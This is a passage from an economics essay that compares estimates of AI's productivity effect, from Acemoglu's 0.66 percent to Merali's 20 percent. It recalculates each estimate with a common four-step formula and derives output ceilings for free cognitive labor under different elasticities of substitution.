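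The constant-elasticity formula gives a rough idea of the difference. Removing 80 percent of an activity with a 4 percent share lowers output by 4 percent if σ is 3, because good alternatives exist, and by 56 percent if σ is 0.2. These values of σ are only illustrations, and we could not infer the true value from sales data here, just as we could not infer it from the architects' pay.

Elliott and Jackson quote a joke that the economist Larry Summers made in 2013. He imagined some economists explaining after a power failure that electricity is only 4 percent of the economy, so losing 80 percent of it could not possibly reduce output by more than about 3 percent.

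The oil shocks of the 1970s are a real example. Production cuts by OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, and later the Iranian revolution and the Iran-Iraq war raised the price of a barrel from $3.50 in 1972 to a peak of $37 in 1980. Baqaee and Farhi estimate that the world's oil supply fell 13 percent below its trend between 1973 and 1980. Crude oil's share of world GDP was 1.8 percent in 1972, so the theorem implies a loss of 0.018 × 13 percent, or 0.23 percent of world output.

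By 1979, however, the share had risen to 7.6 percent, because buyers paid far more for slightly less oil. Baqaee and Farhi use the average of the two shares, 4.7 percent, which gives a loss of 0.61 percent. This is the same second-order correction, but it takes the change in the share from data instead of predicting it from σ. They admit that the size of the oil shock is debatable, but the ratio of 2.6 between the two estimates does not depend on it.

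### Losses and gains of the same size

Abundant oil would have added less than the shortage took away, just as free water adds little for a household that already has enough. Whenever σ is below one, losses are larger than the share implies and gains are smaller. When σ is above one, losses are smaller and gains are larger, because buyers switch from what gets worse to what gets better.

For cognitive labor at *s* = 0.37 and σ = 0.5, the asymmetry is large:

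| Change in effective cognitive labor | Theorem, in logs | Exact |
|---|---|---|
| Falls to a tenth | −57% | −77% |
| Falls to a half | −23% | −27% |
| Doubles | +29% | +23% |
| Rises tenfold | +134% | +50% |

Whole industries tend to be complements, while firms within an industry tend to be substitutes. Baqaee and Farhi conclude that the asymmetry normally reverses for single firms. An accounting firm that becomes ten times better than its rivals can take their customers, so its improvement adds more to output than its current size suggests. When every accounting firm becomes ten times better, none can take customers from the others this way, and other parts of the economy limit the gain. Free cognitive labor resembles the second case once everyone has it.

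Some historical evidence suggests that gains fall short of what initial shares would predict. Baqaee and Farhi calculated that US productivity would have grown by about 87 percent from 1948 to 2014 if each industry had kept its 1948 share while improving at its actual rate. It grew by 68 percent, because industries that improved quickly lost share to those that improved slowly, a process economists call Baumol's cost disease. Complementarity is one possible reason for this shift. Another is that people may want relatively more health care and education as they get richer. The shortfall was modest, about a fifth of the predicted gain over 66 years, but no broad part of the economy became a hundred times more productive than the rest in that time.

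Today's share may be almost irrelevant for extreme changes. In the model economy of *Tail Risk in Production Networks* (Dew-Becker 2023), the damage from a very large loss in one industry depends mainly on how much of the economy uses that industry's output, directly or through suppliers, and on whether σ is above or below one along the supply chain, but not on how far σ is from one. Restaurants and electricity are of similar size in normal times, yet spending on restaurants and hotels fell by 40 percent in early 2020 without a catastrophic fall in GDP.

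In this model, if industries are complements, large gains in one industry hardly spread to others. Once an industry has improved enough, further improvement raises output only through what it sells directly to consumers, because its business customers already have as much as they can use.

Dew-Becker also estimated from US data which industries would do the most damage if they failed. An industry's sales predicted this damage only roughly, with a correlation of about 60 percent. Electricity, trucking and oil came near the top, but so did legal services, which are almost pure cognitive labor. They may rank so high because the model allows too few ways of getting by without lawyers. Still, most companies would soon struggle to borrow, merge or sign large contracts without lawyers, so someone able to disrupt cognitive work could do much more harm than one would expect from its share of GDP.

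## Acemoglu's low estimate and the estimates that use the same method

Acemoglu's estimate is the product of four numbers:

- *e*, the share of labor tasks that AI could do or speed up
- *p*, the share of those tasks on which firms will find AI profitable within ten years
- *c*, the labor cost that AI saves on each of them
- λ, labor's share of the total cost of those tasks

The percentage form of Hulten's theorem turns them into a gain in TFP:

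TFP gain = *e* × *p* × *c* × λ

Other economists have used this formula or a similar one, and their estimates for the United States over ten years range from under 1 percent to about 20 percent. Because the formula only multiplies numbers together, each difference between estimates is easy to trace to the number that causes it.

### Where the four numbers come from

To calculate *e*, Acemoglu averaged Eloundou and colleagues' task ratings within each occupation, then weighted each occupation by its share of the US wage bill. The result was 20 percent (19.9 before rounding).

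The value of *p* comes from a study of computer vision, which is software that interprets images. Svanberg and colleagues estimated that automation would save firms money on only 23 percent of the vision tasks that AI could do. Acemoglu applied the 23 percent to every kind of AI, so in his estimate AI affects 0.20 × 0.23, or 4.6 percent, of all labor tasks within ten years.

For *c* he averaged two results and got 27 percent. Noy and Zhang found a 40 percent gain when people used ChatGPT for professional writing, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a 14 percent gain when customer service workers used an AI assistant. Peng and colleagues found a 56 percent gain for programmers, but Acemoglu left it out because he thought it less likely to apply to other work.

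Tasks also use computers and buildings, so cutting their labor cost by 27 percent cuts their total cost by less. Acemoglu used the labor shares of different industries to arrive at a total saving of 14.4 percent, which makes λ about 0.53. Putting the numbers together gives

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.533 = 0.0066

or 0.66 percent more TFP after ten years. Acemoglu's draft of April 2024 gave 0.71 percent. The draft used 0.57 for λ, and this accounts for the whole difference.

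Acemoglu regards even 0.66 percent as an upper limit, because the experiments tested tasks that are easy for AI to learn. Such tasks have a clear measure of success, and the right action depends on few circumstances. Deciding how to treat a persistent cough is harder, because the right treatment depends heavily on the patient and an AI model may have only doctors' behavior to learn from. Acemoglu classifies at most 73 percent of the exposed tasks as easy and assumes that AI saves a quarter as much on the others, though he calls these assumptions speculative. The average saving is then 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.25, or about 80 percent of what it was, and the gain in TFP falls to 0.53 percent.

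### From TFP to GDP

The rise in GDP also depends on how much equipment firms add. If the capital stock grows in proportion to TFP, which is Acemoglu's simplest assumption, GDP is 0.93 to 1.16 percent higher after ten years. Dividing the two TFP figures by a labor share of 0.57 gives the same range. If firms invest as heavily as they did in earlier kinds of automation, the gain is 1.4 to 1.56 percent. Acemoglu adds that the extra investment makes people better off by less than it raises GDP, because they have to consume less to pay for it.

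Acemoglu names four ways AI can raise productivity, and his calculation covers two of them: taking over tasks and helping people with tasks they still do. It leaves out improvements to tasks that machines already perform, because generative AI mostly affects other tasks. It also leaves out new tasks that AI might create, some of which he expects to be harmful. He excludes scientific discovery too, because he thinks large scientific advances are unlikely within ten years.

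### Rival values for exposure and adoption

The Penn Wharton Budget Model uses Acemoglu's formula and the same 23 percent. But in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, Arnon finds from the same ratings that 40 percent of labor income is exposed, twice the share Acemoglu finds.

Arnon and Acemoglu read those ratings differently. Eloundou and colleagues had sorted tasks into five bands, scored 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, according to whether AI could do none of the task, up to half, 50 to 90 percent, 90 to 99 percent or all of it. Both economists count a task as exposed if AI could do more than half of it. According to Arnon, Acemoglu took the score of 0.5 to mean exactly half and so excluded the whole 50 to 90 percent band. Arnon includes that band with a weight of 0.7, and gives the 90 to 99 percent band a weight of 0.95 where Acemoglu gave it 0.75. If Arnon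 has the definitions right, these changes are more a correction than a difference of opinion, and they would raise Acemoglu's estimate from 0.66 percent to about 1.3 percent.

Arnon also assumes that the saving in labor cost grows from 25 to 40 percent over the coming decades, and spreads the gain over time according to how fast earlier technologies caught on. Arnon estimates that TFP will be 1.5 percent higher by 2035 and 3.7 percent higher by 2075.

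Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, change three of the four numbers:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.068

This is 6.8 percent over ten years, or about 0.7 percentage points a year. Here *e* is 3 times Acemoglu's value, *p* is 2.2 times and *c* is 1.5 times. No single change is extreme, but multiplied together, they make the result about ten times as large.

Their 60 percent comes from a study of the abilities that jobs require rather than the tasks people do in them. It is a share of work, and Aghion and Bunel assume that the share of GDP is similar. Multiplying it by λ gives exposed work 34 percent of GDP, almost the whole cognitive share *s* of 0.37. The 50 percent allows for cheaper computing, and the 40 percent comes from putting the programmers back into the average and using a later, higher figure for customer service. Aghion and Bunel get 0.07 points a year with the lowest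 values they consider reasonable at every step, and 1.24 points with the highest.

They also estimated the gain without these inputs, by comparing AI with earlier technologies. If AI raises productivity growth as much as electricity did in Europe in the 1920s, the gain is 1.3 percentage points a year. If it matches computers and the internet in the United States after 1995, the gain is 0.8 points. These comparisons include the gains from new products and reorganized firms, which the formula leaves out, but they assume that AI is as important as electricity or computers.

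### Estimates from the OECD and Goldman Sachs

Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024), in *Miracle or Myth?*, estimate for the OECD that AI will add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to US TFP growth. They work sector by sector, include the benefit to firms whose suppliers become cheaper, and lower the estimate to account for the growing weight of sectors that AI hardly improves.

An update for the G7 countries, *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025), puts exposure at 50 to 80 percent of tasks in fields such as finance and software, and at about 10 to 30 percent in farming, mining and construction. It projects that 30 to 60 percent of US firms will use AI in their core business by 2034, depending on whether AI spreads like electricity, computers or mobile phones. It puts the gain per task at 30 percent, slightly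 more than Acemoglu's 27. It estimates that AI will add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to the growth of US labor productivity (output per worker), which rises faster than TFP.

Much of the difference from Acemoglu's estimate comes from leaving out λ, which nearly doubles the result. They apply the 30 percent to all costs, not only to labor, because a worker who finishes sooner also frees a desk and a computer. That reasoning is fair for a desk, but a power company's grid costs just as much when its accountants work faster.

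Goldman Sachs published the best-known of the high estimates. Briggs and Kodnani (2023), in *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*, estimated that AI could eventually raise annual global GDP by 7 percent. This is an increase in the level of GDP, not growth of 7 percent a year. Fortune (2025) reports that the bank expected full adoption to raise US labor productivity by 15 percent.

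The bank estimates that AI could automate about 25 percent of labor tasks in advanced economies, compared with Acemoglu's 4.6 percent. With a labor share of 0.6, a 15 percent rise in labor productivity corresponds to a rise of about 9 percent in TFP if capital keeps pace. To raise TFP that much by automating a quarter of all tasks, AI would have to cut the labor cost of those tasks by 60 percent, about twice the savings found in the early experiments.

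The two forecasts also begin at different times. Acemoglu's ten years started in 2024, while Goldman Sachs counts about ten years from when most businesses have adopted AI. When the bank gives a date, its number is much lower, at 0.4 points of extra US growth by 2034.

In 2023, Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek projected an 18 percent gain with an even simpler calculation. As Cunningham quotes them, they suppose that AI makes cognitive workers 30 percent more productive and that cognitive work is 60 percent of the economy, measured by wages. Multiplying the two gives 18 percent. But 60 percent of wages is only 36 percent of GDP, and a 30 percent rise in productivity cuts the labor cost of the same output by 23 percent. With both corrections the gain is 8 percent, and only if all cognitive workers use AI.

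### An estimate from conversations with Claude

In November 2025, Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory of Anthropic used 100,000 conversations between people and Claude in place of the handful of experiments. Claude estimated how long each task would take a professional without AI, and how long it had taken the person with Claude's help. By these estimates, AI saved 80 percent of the time on average. Teachers developed teaching material in 11 minutes instead of 4.5 hours, while people checking diagnostic images saved only 20 percent of their time.

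Tamkin and McCrory then weighted each task by the time workers spend on it and their pay, and assumed that tasks missing from the conversations gained nothing. They estimated that if the whole economy adopted AI over ten years, US labor productivity would grow by an extra 1.8 percent a year and TFP by an extra 1.1 percent. They hold AI's abilities fixed at their 2025 level and say that this is not a prediction.

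The time savings are hard to verify. Claude estimates them from conversations, which don't show the work people do afterward, such as checking or rewriting an answer. In a test on software tasks with known completion times, Claude's estimates correlated at 0.44 with the actual times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. This is good enough to rank tasks, but it doesn't establish that the average saving is right. Randomized experiments have mostly found smaller savings, and some found that AI slowed people down.

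The arithmetic matters as much as the data here. Tamkin and McCrory measure gains in logs, and an 80 percent saving of time makes work 5 times as productive, which is a log gain of 1.61. A total of 18 percent over ten years is therefore what one would get if AI sped up about 11 percent of all paid work by that much. For those same tasks, Acemoglu's percentage form gives

0.11 × 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.053

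or about 5 percent more TFP after ten years, half of what the log form gives with its implicit assumption that σ is one.

The Anthropic Economic Index report of January 2026 tested this assumption on a million conversations and a million records from companies that had built Claude into their own software. With σ at 0.5 between the tasks within each occupation, the extra growth in labor productivity fell from 1.8 points a year to between 0.7 and 0.9. With σ at 1.5, it rose to between 2.2 and 2.6. The report also multiplied each time saving by the share of attempts that succeeded. This adjustment alone lowered the estimate from 1.8 to between 1.0 and 1.2, and combining it with σ at 0.5 lowered the estimate to between 0.6 and 0.8.

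The report counts only tasks that appeared at least 200 times in the million conversations. This threshold is less visible than the other choices but had a larger effect, because it determines how much of the economy counts as affected. Lowering it to 15 would raise the estimate to about 5 points a year. The higher threshold is more sensible, since a task that comes up only 15 times in a million conversations is hardly one that firms have handed over to AI.

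### Twenty percent from a scaling experiment

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) reports an experiment with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Each did a task from their profession, either alone or with one of 13 language models. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average. The base pay was $15 per acceptable task, so earnings per minute measured speed. People with AI earned 81 percent more per minute. Each year of progress in the models cut the time by about 8 percent.

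To forecast the next decade, Merali projects this trend five years ahead. After five years a task takes 0.92⁵, or 66 percent, of the time it takes with current AI. The gain over a person without AI is then

1.813 / 0.92⁵ − 1 = 1.751

or 175 percent. Merali puts this number in the place of Acemoglu's 27 percent and drops the 23 percent step, on the ground that running a language model costs almost nothing compared with a professional's wage:

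0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57 = 0.199

This gives a gain of about 20 percent. However, the formula needs the share of cost saved, and Merali's own definition shows that 175 percent is a gain in output per minute. No technology can save 175 percent of a cost. A worker who produces 2.75 times as much per minute needs 36 percent of the time for each task, so the saving is 64 percent, and the result becomes

0.199 × 0.64 × 0.57 = 0.073

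or about 7 percent.

Acemoglu's own 27 percent figure also mixes speed gains with cost savings, but this makes little difference when the gains are small. A worker who gets 14 percent more done cuts the cost of each task by 12 percent, whereas one who gets 175 percent more done cuts it by only 64 percent.

The 20 percent figure is correct only if σ is infinite, meaning that extra consulting reports could replace food and housing without limit. In the constant-elasticity model, with the exposed work earning 11.3 percent of GDP and becoming 2.75 times as productive, output rises by 7.8 percent if σ is 0.5 and by 12 percent if σ is 1.

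The corrected figure also depends less on the forecast of AI progress. Merali uses the fifth year as an average for the decade, although output at the end of the decade should depend on the models available then. By the tenth year, workers with AI would be more than four times as productive as those without it. Merali's formula would then give 36 percent, while the cost-based formula gives 8.6 percent. The cost-based figure rises less because once AI has removed most of the cost of a task, speeding up the task further saves little more.

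In the experiment, the best models working alone earned average grades above 6 out of 7, but people using them got about 4.3, hardly better than people using weak models. People without AI got 3.5. Because the participants made the best models' work worse, an estimate based on AI as an assistant may be too low for a firm that lets AI do the whole task. But the gains were much smaller for tasks that required several steps with other software, though the participants' chatbots had few of the tools that AI agents now use.

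### The estimates side by side

The table applies Acemoglu's four steps to every estimate. The last column uses the cost saved instead of the gain in speed, and multiplies by the labor share where the original calculation did not. Arnon gives no single labor share, so the column uses 0.57 for that estimate, along with full adoption.

| Estimate | Exposed (*e*) | Used (*p*) | Cost saved (*c*) | Labor share (λ) | Published gain over ten years | TFP gain from all four steps |
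|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.53 | 0.66% | 0.66% |
| Arnon | 40% | 23% | 25 to 40% | 0.57 | 1.5% by 2035 | 1.3 to 2.1% |
| Filippucci and colleagues, 2024 | by sector | by scenario | 30% | left out | 2.5 to 6% | 1.4 to 3.4% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 11%, implied | 100% | 80% | 0.60 | 11% | 5% |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 0.57 | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| Merali | 20% | 100% | 64% | 0.57 | 20% | 7% |
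| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek | 60% | 100% | 23% | 0.60 | 18% | 8% |
| Goldman Sachs | 25%, including *p* | | 60%, implied | 0.60 | 15% (labor productivity) | 9% |

The published gains differ by a factor of 30, and the recalculated gains by a factor of 14. Most of the remaining difference comes from *e* and *p*, which determine how much work AI will affect. Acemoglu's value of 4.6 percent is the lowest, about half of the next lowest, Arnon's 9 percent.

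Economists have also applied the method to Europe. Cunningham lists two estimates: one done for the European Central Bank, of about 0.3 points of TFP a year in the euro area, and one from the International Monetary Fund, of about 1 percent over five years for Europe as a whole. The IMF study also found that European regulation could reduce the gain by more than 30 percent if the rules halved exposure in the work they cover.

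### The inputs in late 2026

Acemoglu's exposure figure rests on the ratings from 2023. The best models of late 2026 often complete programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. According to the Anthropic report of January 2026, people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in 49 percent of jobs, up from 36 percent in an earlier count. Even if models had not improved since 2023, Arnon's reading of the ratings would put *e* at 40 percent, so Acemoglu's 20 percent is now hard to defend.

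Adoption is harder to measure because estimates depend on what counts as use. In late 2025 a Goldman Sachs survey found that 37 percent of companies were using AI, while the Census Bureau's estimate was 10 percent, according to Axios' *AI is not to blame for labor market woes (yet)* (2025). The bank had asked its investment bankers about their clients, who are probably larger than the average firm. Neither number is *p*, since a company that uses AI may use it for only a few of the tasks AI could do. Computers and the internet reached 40 to 50 percent of workers within about ten years after they were introduced, and early surveys suggest that generative AI is spreading somewhat faster.

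Buying AI tools is also easier than rearranging a business around them. Goldman Sachs found that firms are investing in reorganizing their work more slowly than they did during the computer boom of the 1990s (Fortune, 2026). The bank acknowledges that official statistics may miss some of this spending. A survey by the Atlanta Federal Reserve suggests it will total about $280 billion in 2026.

Estimates of savings per task have changed less than one might expect. *Goldman finds 'no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity'* (Lichtenberg 2026) reports gains of around 30 percent in two uses of AI, close to Acemoglu's 27 percent. Merali's participants worked 81 percent faster, which means they saved 45 percent of their time. The estimate from the Claude conversations is higher, at 80 percent, but it leaves out time spent checking.

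As of March 2026, Goldman Sachs had found no link between AI and economy-wide productivity. This doesn't count for or against any of the forecasts. Arnon expected AI to add only 0.01 points to growth in 2025, too little to detect in national statistics, and Goldman Sachs did not expect a measurable effect before 2027.

A cautious update might set *e* at 40 percent, *p* at 30 percent and *c* at 30 percent, which would raise TFP by 2 percent over ten years. With *p* at 50 percent and *c* at the 45 percent Merali measured, the gain is 5 percent. Dividing by the labor share, as Acemoglu does, gives GDP gains of 3.6 and 9 percent. With these updated inputs, his method gives gains 3 to 8 times as large as his forecast, but still far less than a doubling of output.

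### Objections and replies

Aghion and Bunel object mainly to the 23 percent figure. It assumes that the cost of AI stays at its 2024 level for ten years, and it comes from computer vision, where progress has been slower than in language. If computing costs fall by 22 percent a year, as they did in the years before 2022, about half of the exposed vision tasks become profitable to automate within a decade. If costs halve every year, about 80 percent do. Acemoglu considered cheaper chips and found that they would raise his estimate only to about 0.9 percent. But putting 50 percent into his formula gives 1.4 percent, and 80 percent gives 2.3 percent. For language models, the price of computing is probably the wrong obstacle to study, since a worker's time costs far more than the model's, and much of the remaining cost comes from checking the model's work and fitting it into the business.

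A critic could also say that the experiments he used tested early, weak tools. Acemoglu answers that they tested easy tasks, so later savings could well be smaller. The conversations with Claude offer a partial check. Tasks that required a high school education went 9 times as fast with Claude, and those that required a college degree went 12 times as fast. Claude succeeded at 66 percent of the harder tasks and 70 percent of the simplest, but the harder ones still gained more after an adjustment for failures. Acemoglu had assumed that AI would save only a quarter as much on hard tasks as on easy ones. The comparison is imperfect because he doesn't define hard tasks by years of schooling, and people choose which tasks to bring to Claude.

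The most serious objection is that the formula cannot include the gains from reorganizing work around a new technology. Early electric factories kept the layout of the older mills, in which one long rotating shaft drove every machine, so similar machines had to stand side by side. Electricity raised productivity substantially only after each machine got its own small motor. Firms could then arrange machines in the order the work required, which led to the assembly line. An economist in 1900 who multiplied power's share of factory costs by the saving from an electric motor would have missed most of the gain. AI may likewise be worth more to firms that reorganize their work around it.

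Acemoglu accepts that new tasks and new ways of organizing production could matter more than the savings he counts, but he objects that nobody has said what they are. "Where will the new tasks for humans with generative AI come from?" he asks in MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*. This is a good reason to leave them out of a calculation, but not a reason to expect their effects to be small, since people in 1900 could not have described the assembly line either.

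Similarly, he accepts that AI could speed up science but doubts that it will do so soon. Merali's figures and Aghion and Bunel's also leave out faster research, so none of the results in the table includes it.

Acemoglu has said that half a percent in ten years is better than nothing, though "disappointing relative to the promises" of the industry, and he has never presented the estimate as a dismissal of AI. In the paper he stresses that any such forecast depends on speculative assumptions, and that the formula is useful for disciplining them. It does this well, because anyone who expects a gain of 20 percent within ten years has to say which tasks AI will do, how many firms will use it for them and how much they will save, or explain where the rest of the gain comes from.

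### Why the figure sets no limit

In Acemoglu's forecast, AI affects 4.6 percent of tasks, and the labor on those tasks earns about 2.4 percent of GDP. The cognitive share *s* is 37 percent, about 15 times as much. AI saves 27 percent of the labor cost on the tasks it affects, while free cognitive labor would save 100 percent, or 3.7 times as much. Changing only these two numbers makes the gain 56 times as large, or 37 percent, which is the most that the percentage form can give for cognitive labor.

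His formula thus gives both 0.66 percent and 37 percent. The smaller number reflects his forecast of how much firms will use early AI by 2034, and nearly all of the difference comes from cognitive work that he expects people to still be doing then, at nearly the same cost. Even if Acemoglu is exactly right about 2034, free cognitive labor might add 37 percent to output, or several times that, because the formula is accurate only for small savings.

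## What output becomes when cognitive work costs nothing

Unlike Acemoglu's formula, a complete production function can handle a saving of 100 percent. With *s* at 0.37, the output gain ranges from almost zero to unlimited, depending on σ and on what the displaced workers do next.

### The ceiling

This is the constant-elasticity function that tested Hulten's theorem, with *A* as the productivity of cognitive labor and all other inputs fixed:

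*Y* = [(1 − *s*) + *s* × *A*^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The second term in the brackets belongs to cognitive labor. If σ is below one, the exponent on *A* is negative, so this term shrinks as cognitive labor improves. At σ = 0.5 it is 0.37/*A*, which is 0.37 today, 0.037 after a tenfold improvement and zero in the limit. Only the first term is then left, and output is

*Y* = (1 − *s*)^(−σ/(1−σ))

At σ = 0.5 this is 1/0.63, or 1.59 times present output. *A* has dropped out of the formula, so output is the same whether machines do a million or a billion times as much cognitive work as people do now.

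Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, derive the same limit from a model that divides tasks into those that machines can do with infinite productivity and those that stay as they are. For small shares, they approximate the gain as σ/(1−σ) times the share. This is a quarter of the share at σ = 0.2, the share itself at σ = 0.5 and three times the share at σ = 0.75. The approximation is too low for a share as large as 0.37, where the exact gain at σ = 0.5 is 59 percent.

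### When the displaced workers do something else

The formula leaves cognitive workers at their desks, where another hour of their thinking is worth nothing. They would be more useful elsewhere.

In the town that produces only houses, architects earned a fifth of all income. If blueprints become free and the architects learn to lay bricks as well as anyone, the town has 1/0.8, or 1.25, times as much bricklaying. Even at σ = 0, where extra blueprints are useless, it builds 25 percent more houses. At σ = 0.5, the free blueprints add another 25 percent, so the town builds 1.56 times as many houses as before.

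More generally, the freed inputs were a fraction *s* of all inputs, and moving them multiplies the inputs to the remaining tasks by 1/(1 − *s*). With constant returns to scale, output rises by the same factor:

*Y* = (1 − *s*)^(−σ/(1−σ)) × 1/(1 − *s*) = (1 − *s*)^(−1/(1−σ))

The table gives both limits for *s* = 0.37, as multiples of present output.

| σ | Nobody moves | All freed inputs move |
|---|---|---|
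| 0 | 1.00 | 1.59 |
| 0.2 | 1.12 | 1.78 |
| 0.3 | 1.22 | 1.93 |
| 0.5 | 1.59 | 2.52 |
| 0.75 | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| 0.9 | 64 | 102 |
| 1 or more | no ceiling | no ceiling |

The second column is always 1.59 times the first, so when σ is low, most of the gain comes from moving the former thinkers to other work. At σ = 0.2, unlimited thinking raises output by 12 percent, and moving those people raises the resulting output by another 59 percent.

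But the second column's estimate is generous. It adds displaced workers to inputs that account for 63 cents of each dollar of GDP, and 40 of those cents go to the owners of machines, buildings and land. The formula assumes a former accountant could replace a truck or a warehouse as easily as he could replace a truck driver. If displaced workers can only do work that people do now, the gain is smaller, as the worked example below shows.

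### Why there is no ceiling at σ of one or more

When σ is below one, output has a ceiling because the cognitive share shrinks as *A* grows. At σ = 0.5, the tenth doubling of *A* raises output by only 0.06 percent, and even infinitely many doublings would raise it by a finite amount.

At σ = 1, buyers spend 37 percent of their income on cognitive labor whatever its price, and every doubling raises output by 29 percent. When σ is above 1, that share grows toward 100 percent, and each doubling raises output by a larger percentage than the one before. At σ = 2, a hundredfold improvement multiplies output by 19.

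If the elasticity of substitution between cognitive work and other inputs is below one, an economist can ignore the cost of chips and electricity, because output is close to its ceiling long before that cost reaches zero. If the elasticity is one or higher, calling cognitive work "free" is too imprecise, because output depends on how much of it the economy can afford, and therefore on the small cost that remains.

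The ceiling also becomes less useful as σ approaches one from below, because output stays far below it even after very large improvements. At σ = 0.9, the ceiling is 64 times present output. But if no workers move to other jobs, a thousandfold improvement in cognitive labor raises output to only 7 times its present level, and a millionfold improvement raises it to only 22 times, so the 64 should not be used as a forecast.

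σ might not stay at one or more all the way to the limit. In the town, σ = 1 would mean that the mayor could dismiss half the bricklayers and still get the same number of houses by ordering 16 times as many blueprints. At σ = 2, the mayor could dismiss all the bricklayers, and with a hundred times as many blueprints the town would build four times as many houses as it does now.

*Hardware and Software* (Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka, 2024) rules this out by assumption. It describes all production as physical action guided by information. Hardware includes physical labor, machines and the computers that AI runs on, while software includes human thinking and AI. Production needs both, and the two are complements, so σ is below one.

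This is convincing for houses but less so for GDP as a whole. GDP also includes films, tax advice and computer games, and people may be happy to spend more of their money on these instead of on bigger houses. If so, σ for the whole economy could be above one over a long range, even though cognitive work can't replace the physical work of building a house. The ceiling would then depend on how far people's tastes can shift, as well as on how builders work.

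### Jones's figures for software and for all cognitive labor

Software is 2 percent of GDP, and Jones said in a talk at Stanford in May 2026 that having infinite software today would make us just 2 percent richer. The formula gives 1/0.98 at σ = 0.5, which is also a gain of 2 percent. The gain is 0.9 percent at σ = 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti use for most of their work, and 6 percent at σ = 0.75.

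The slides give the rule that an infinite amount of a task raises GDP by that task's share. The rule works only for small shares and for σ close to 0.5. It also applies only to the tasks that software does now. If cheap software took over bookkeepers' work, their pay would also count toward the share, and the gain would be larger than 2 percent.

Jones and Tonetti assume that two thirds of GDP goes to workers and that half of this pays for work someone could do remotely with a computer, so the share for cognitive labor, *s*, is one third. At σ = 0.3 they report that output rises 18 percent, though the formula gives 19.0 percent before rounding. At σ = 0.5 output rises 50 percent, and at σ = 0.75 it is 3.4 times its present level. They find 18 percent small for infinite productivity in a third of the economy, and they attribute the small gain to the two thirds that do not improve.

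Taylor's account on Conversable Economist of the 19 percent gain in Jones's solo essay does not mention σ. With *s* at one half, the share Taylor reports, the formula gives 19 percent when σ is 0.2:

(1/0.5)^(0.2/0.8) = 2^0.25 = 1.19

But a share of one third with σ at 0.3 also gives 19 percent, so a reader cannot tell from the result alone which assumptions produced it.

An earlier version of the essay apparently had a much higher number. Thinking A.I.des' *The Compounding Fail*, a critical blog post about that version, cites a summary in which automating cognitive labor raises GDP by roughly 50 percent over a decade. The formula gives exactly 50 percent for *s* = 1/3 and σ = 0.5. The post also makes the fair but minor complaint that Jones turned 50 percent over ten years into 5 percent a year, when compounding makes it 4.1 percent.

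If these values are right, the estimate fell from 50 to 19 percent even though the assumed share of cognitive labor rose from a third to a half. At the old σ, the larger share would have raised the gain from 50 to 100 percent. The lower σ, which reflects a more pessimistic view of how well thinking can replace other things, more than offset this increase. With the share of 0.37 used here, σ = 0.2 gives a gain of 12 percent.

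Jones and Tonetti also consider a case where far more than cognitive labor is free. Suppose machines do 95 percent of all tasks with infinite productivity, and people still do the rest, such as teaching kindergarten, rewiring buildings or caring for patients with dementia. Output rises by a factor of 20^(σ/(1−σ)), which is 20 at σ = 0.5 but only 3.6 at σ = 0.3. After that, output per worker grows only as fast as people get better at the last 5 percent. Jones and Tonetti estimate that people have improved very slowly at the tasks they do without machines, so the result would be a one-time rise in output followed by little growth.

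The calculation assumes a fixed list of tasks and treats inventions as new ways of doing them. Farmers, for example, have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plow, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. Unlimited thinking might well produce a better tractor, which would raise productivity in the part of the economy that the formula treats as unchanged. The ceiling therefore applies only to cognitive labor that does today's cognitive work, and leaves out what that labor might invent.

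### Barnett's doubling and tenfold growth

Barnett's calculation for Epoch AI uses the same kind of production function, with remote and non-remote work as its only inputs. Besides the 34 percent share and the 100- to 1,000-fold rise in remote work, Barnett assumes that half of the displaced remote workers move to non-remote jobs.

At σ = 0.5, Barnett's pessimistic case, the function is simple enough to check by hand:

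1/*Y* = 0.34/*R* + 0.66/*N*

*R* and *N* are the amounts of remote and non-remote work as multiples of today's. Out of every 100 workers, 34 were remote, and 17 of them move to non-remote work. That raises the number of non-remote workers from 66 to 83, so *N* is 1.26. Output is 1.89 times its present level when *R* is 100 and 1.90 times when *R* is 1,000, which Barnett rounds to a doubling.

If nobody changed jobs, the result would be 1.5, so more than 40% of the gain comes from the 17% of people who do. The extra 900 multiples of digital workers add almost nothing.

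In the optimistic case, where σ is 10, Barnett gives a gain of more than tenfold. But the formula gives about 31 times present output with 100 times the remote work, and about 300 times with 1,000 times. Barnett calls tenfold growth probable and says a hundredfold expansion does not seem out of the question, so this conclusion is cautious compared with the formula's results.

In such an economy, non-remote work would be only 26 percent above its present level, as in the pessimistic case. People would get about a quarter more hours of cooking, nursing and roofing, and the rest of the thirtyfold gain would be work done through a computer, which would earn 96 percent of income. GDP would be 31 times as high in a meaningful sense only if people wanted those extra computer-based services almost as much as more food, care and housing. Barnett infers a high σ mainly from how well the US economy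 coped with remote work in 2020, when the mix of goods changed far less than it would here.

Barnett also converts the results into growth rates. Doubling GDP in a decade takes growth of about 7 percent a year, and multiplying it by ten takes more than 25 percent. The production function doesn't determine how long the increase takes, so the decade is an assumption.

### A worked example in three steps

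Neither of these calculations shows separately what happens to workers and to capital. The example below does. It is an illustration, not a published estimate, though its inputs are the ones that Korinek and colleagues use: a labor share of 60 percent, of which 62.4 percent goes to cognitive workers, and σ at 0.5. Before rounding, *s* is 0.374. Other labor has a share of 0.226 and capital has 0.400. Output is then

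1/*Y* = 0.374/*A* + 0.226/*N* + 0.400/*K*

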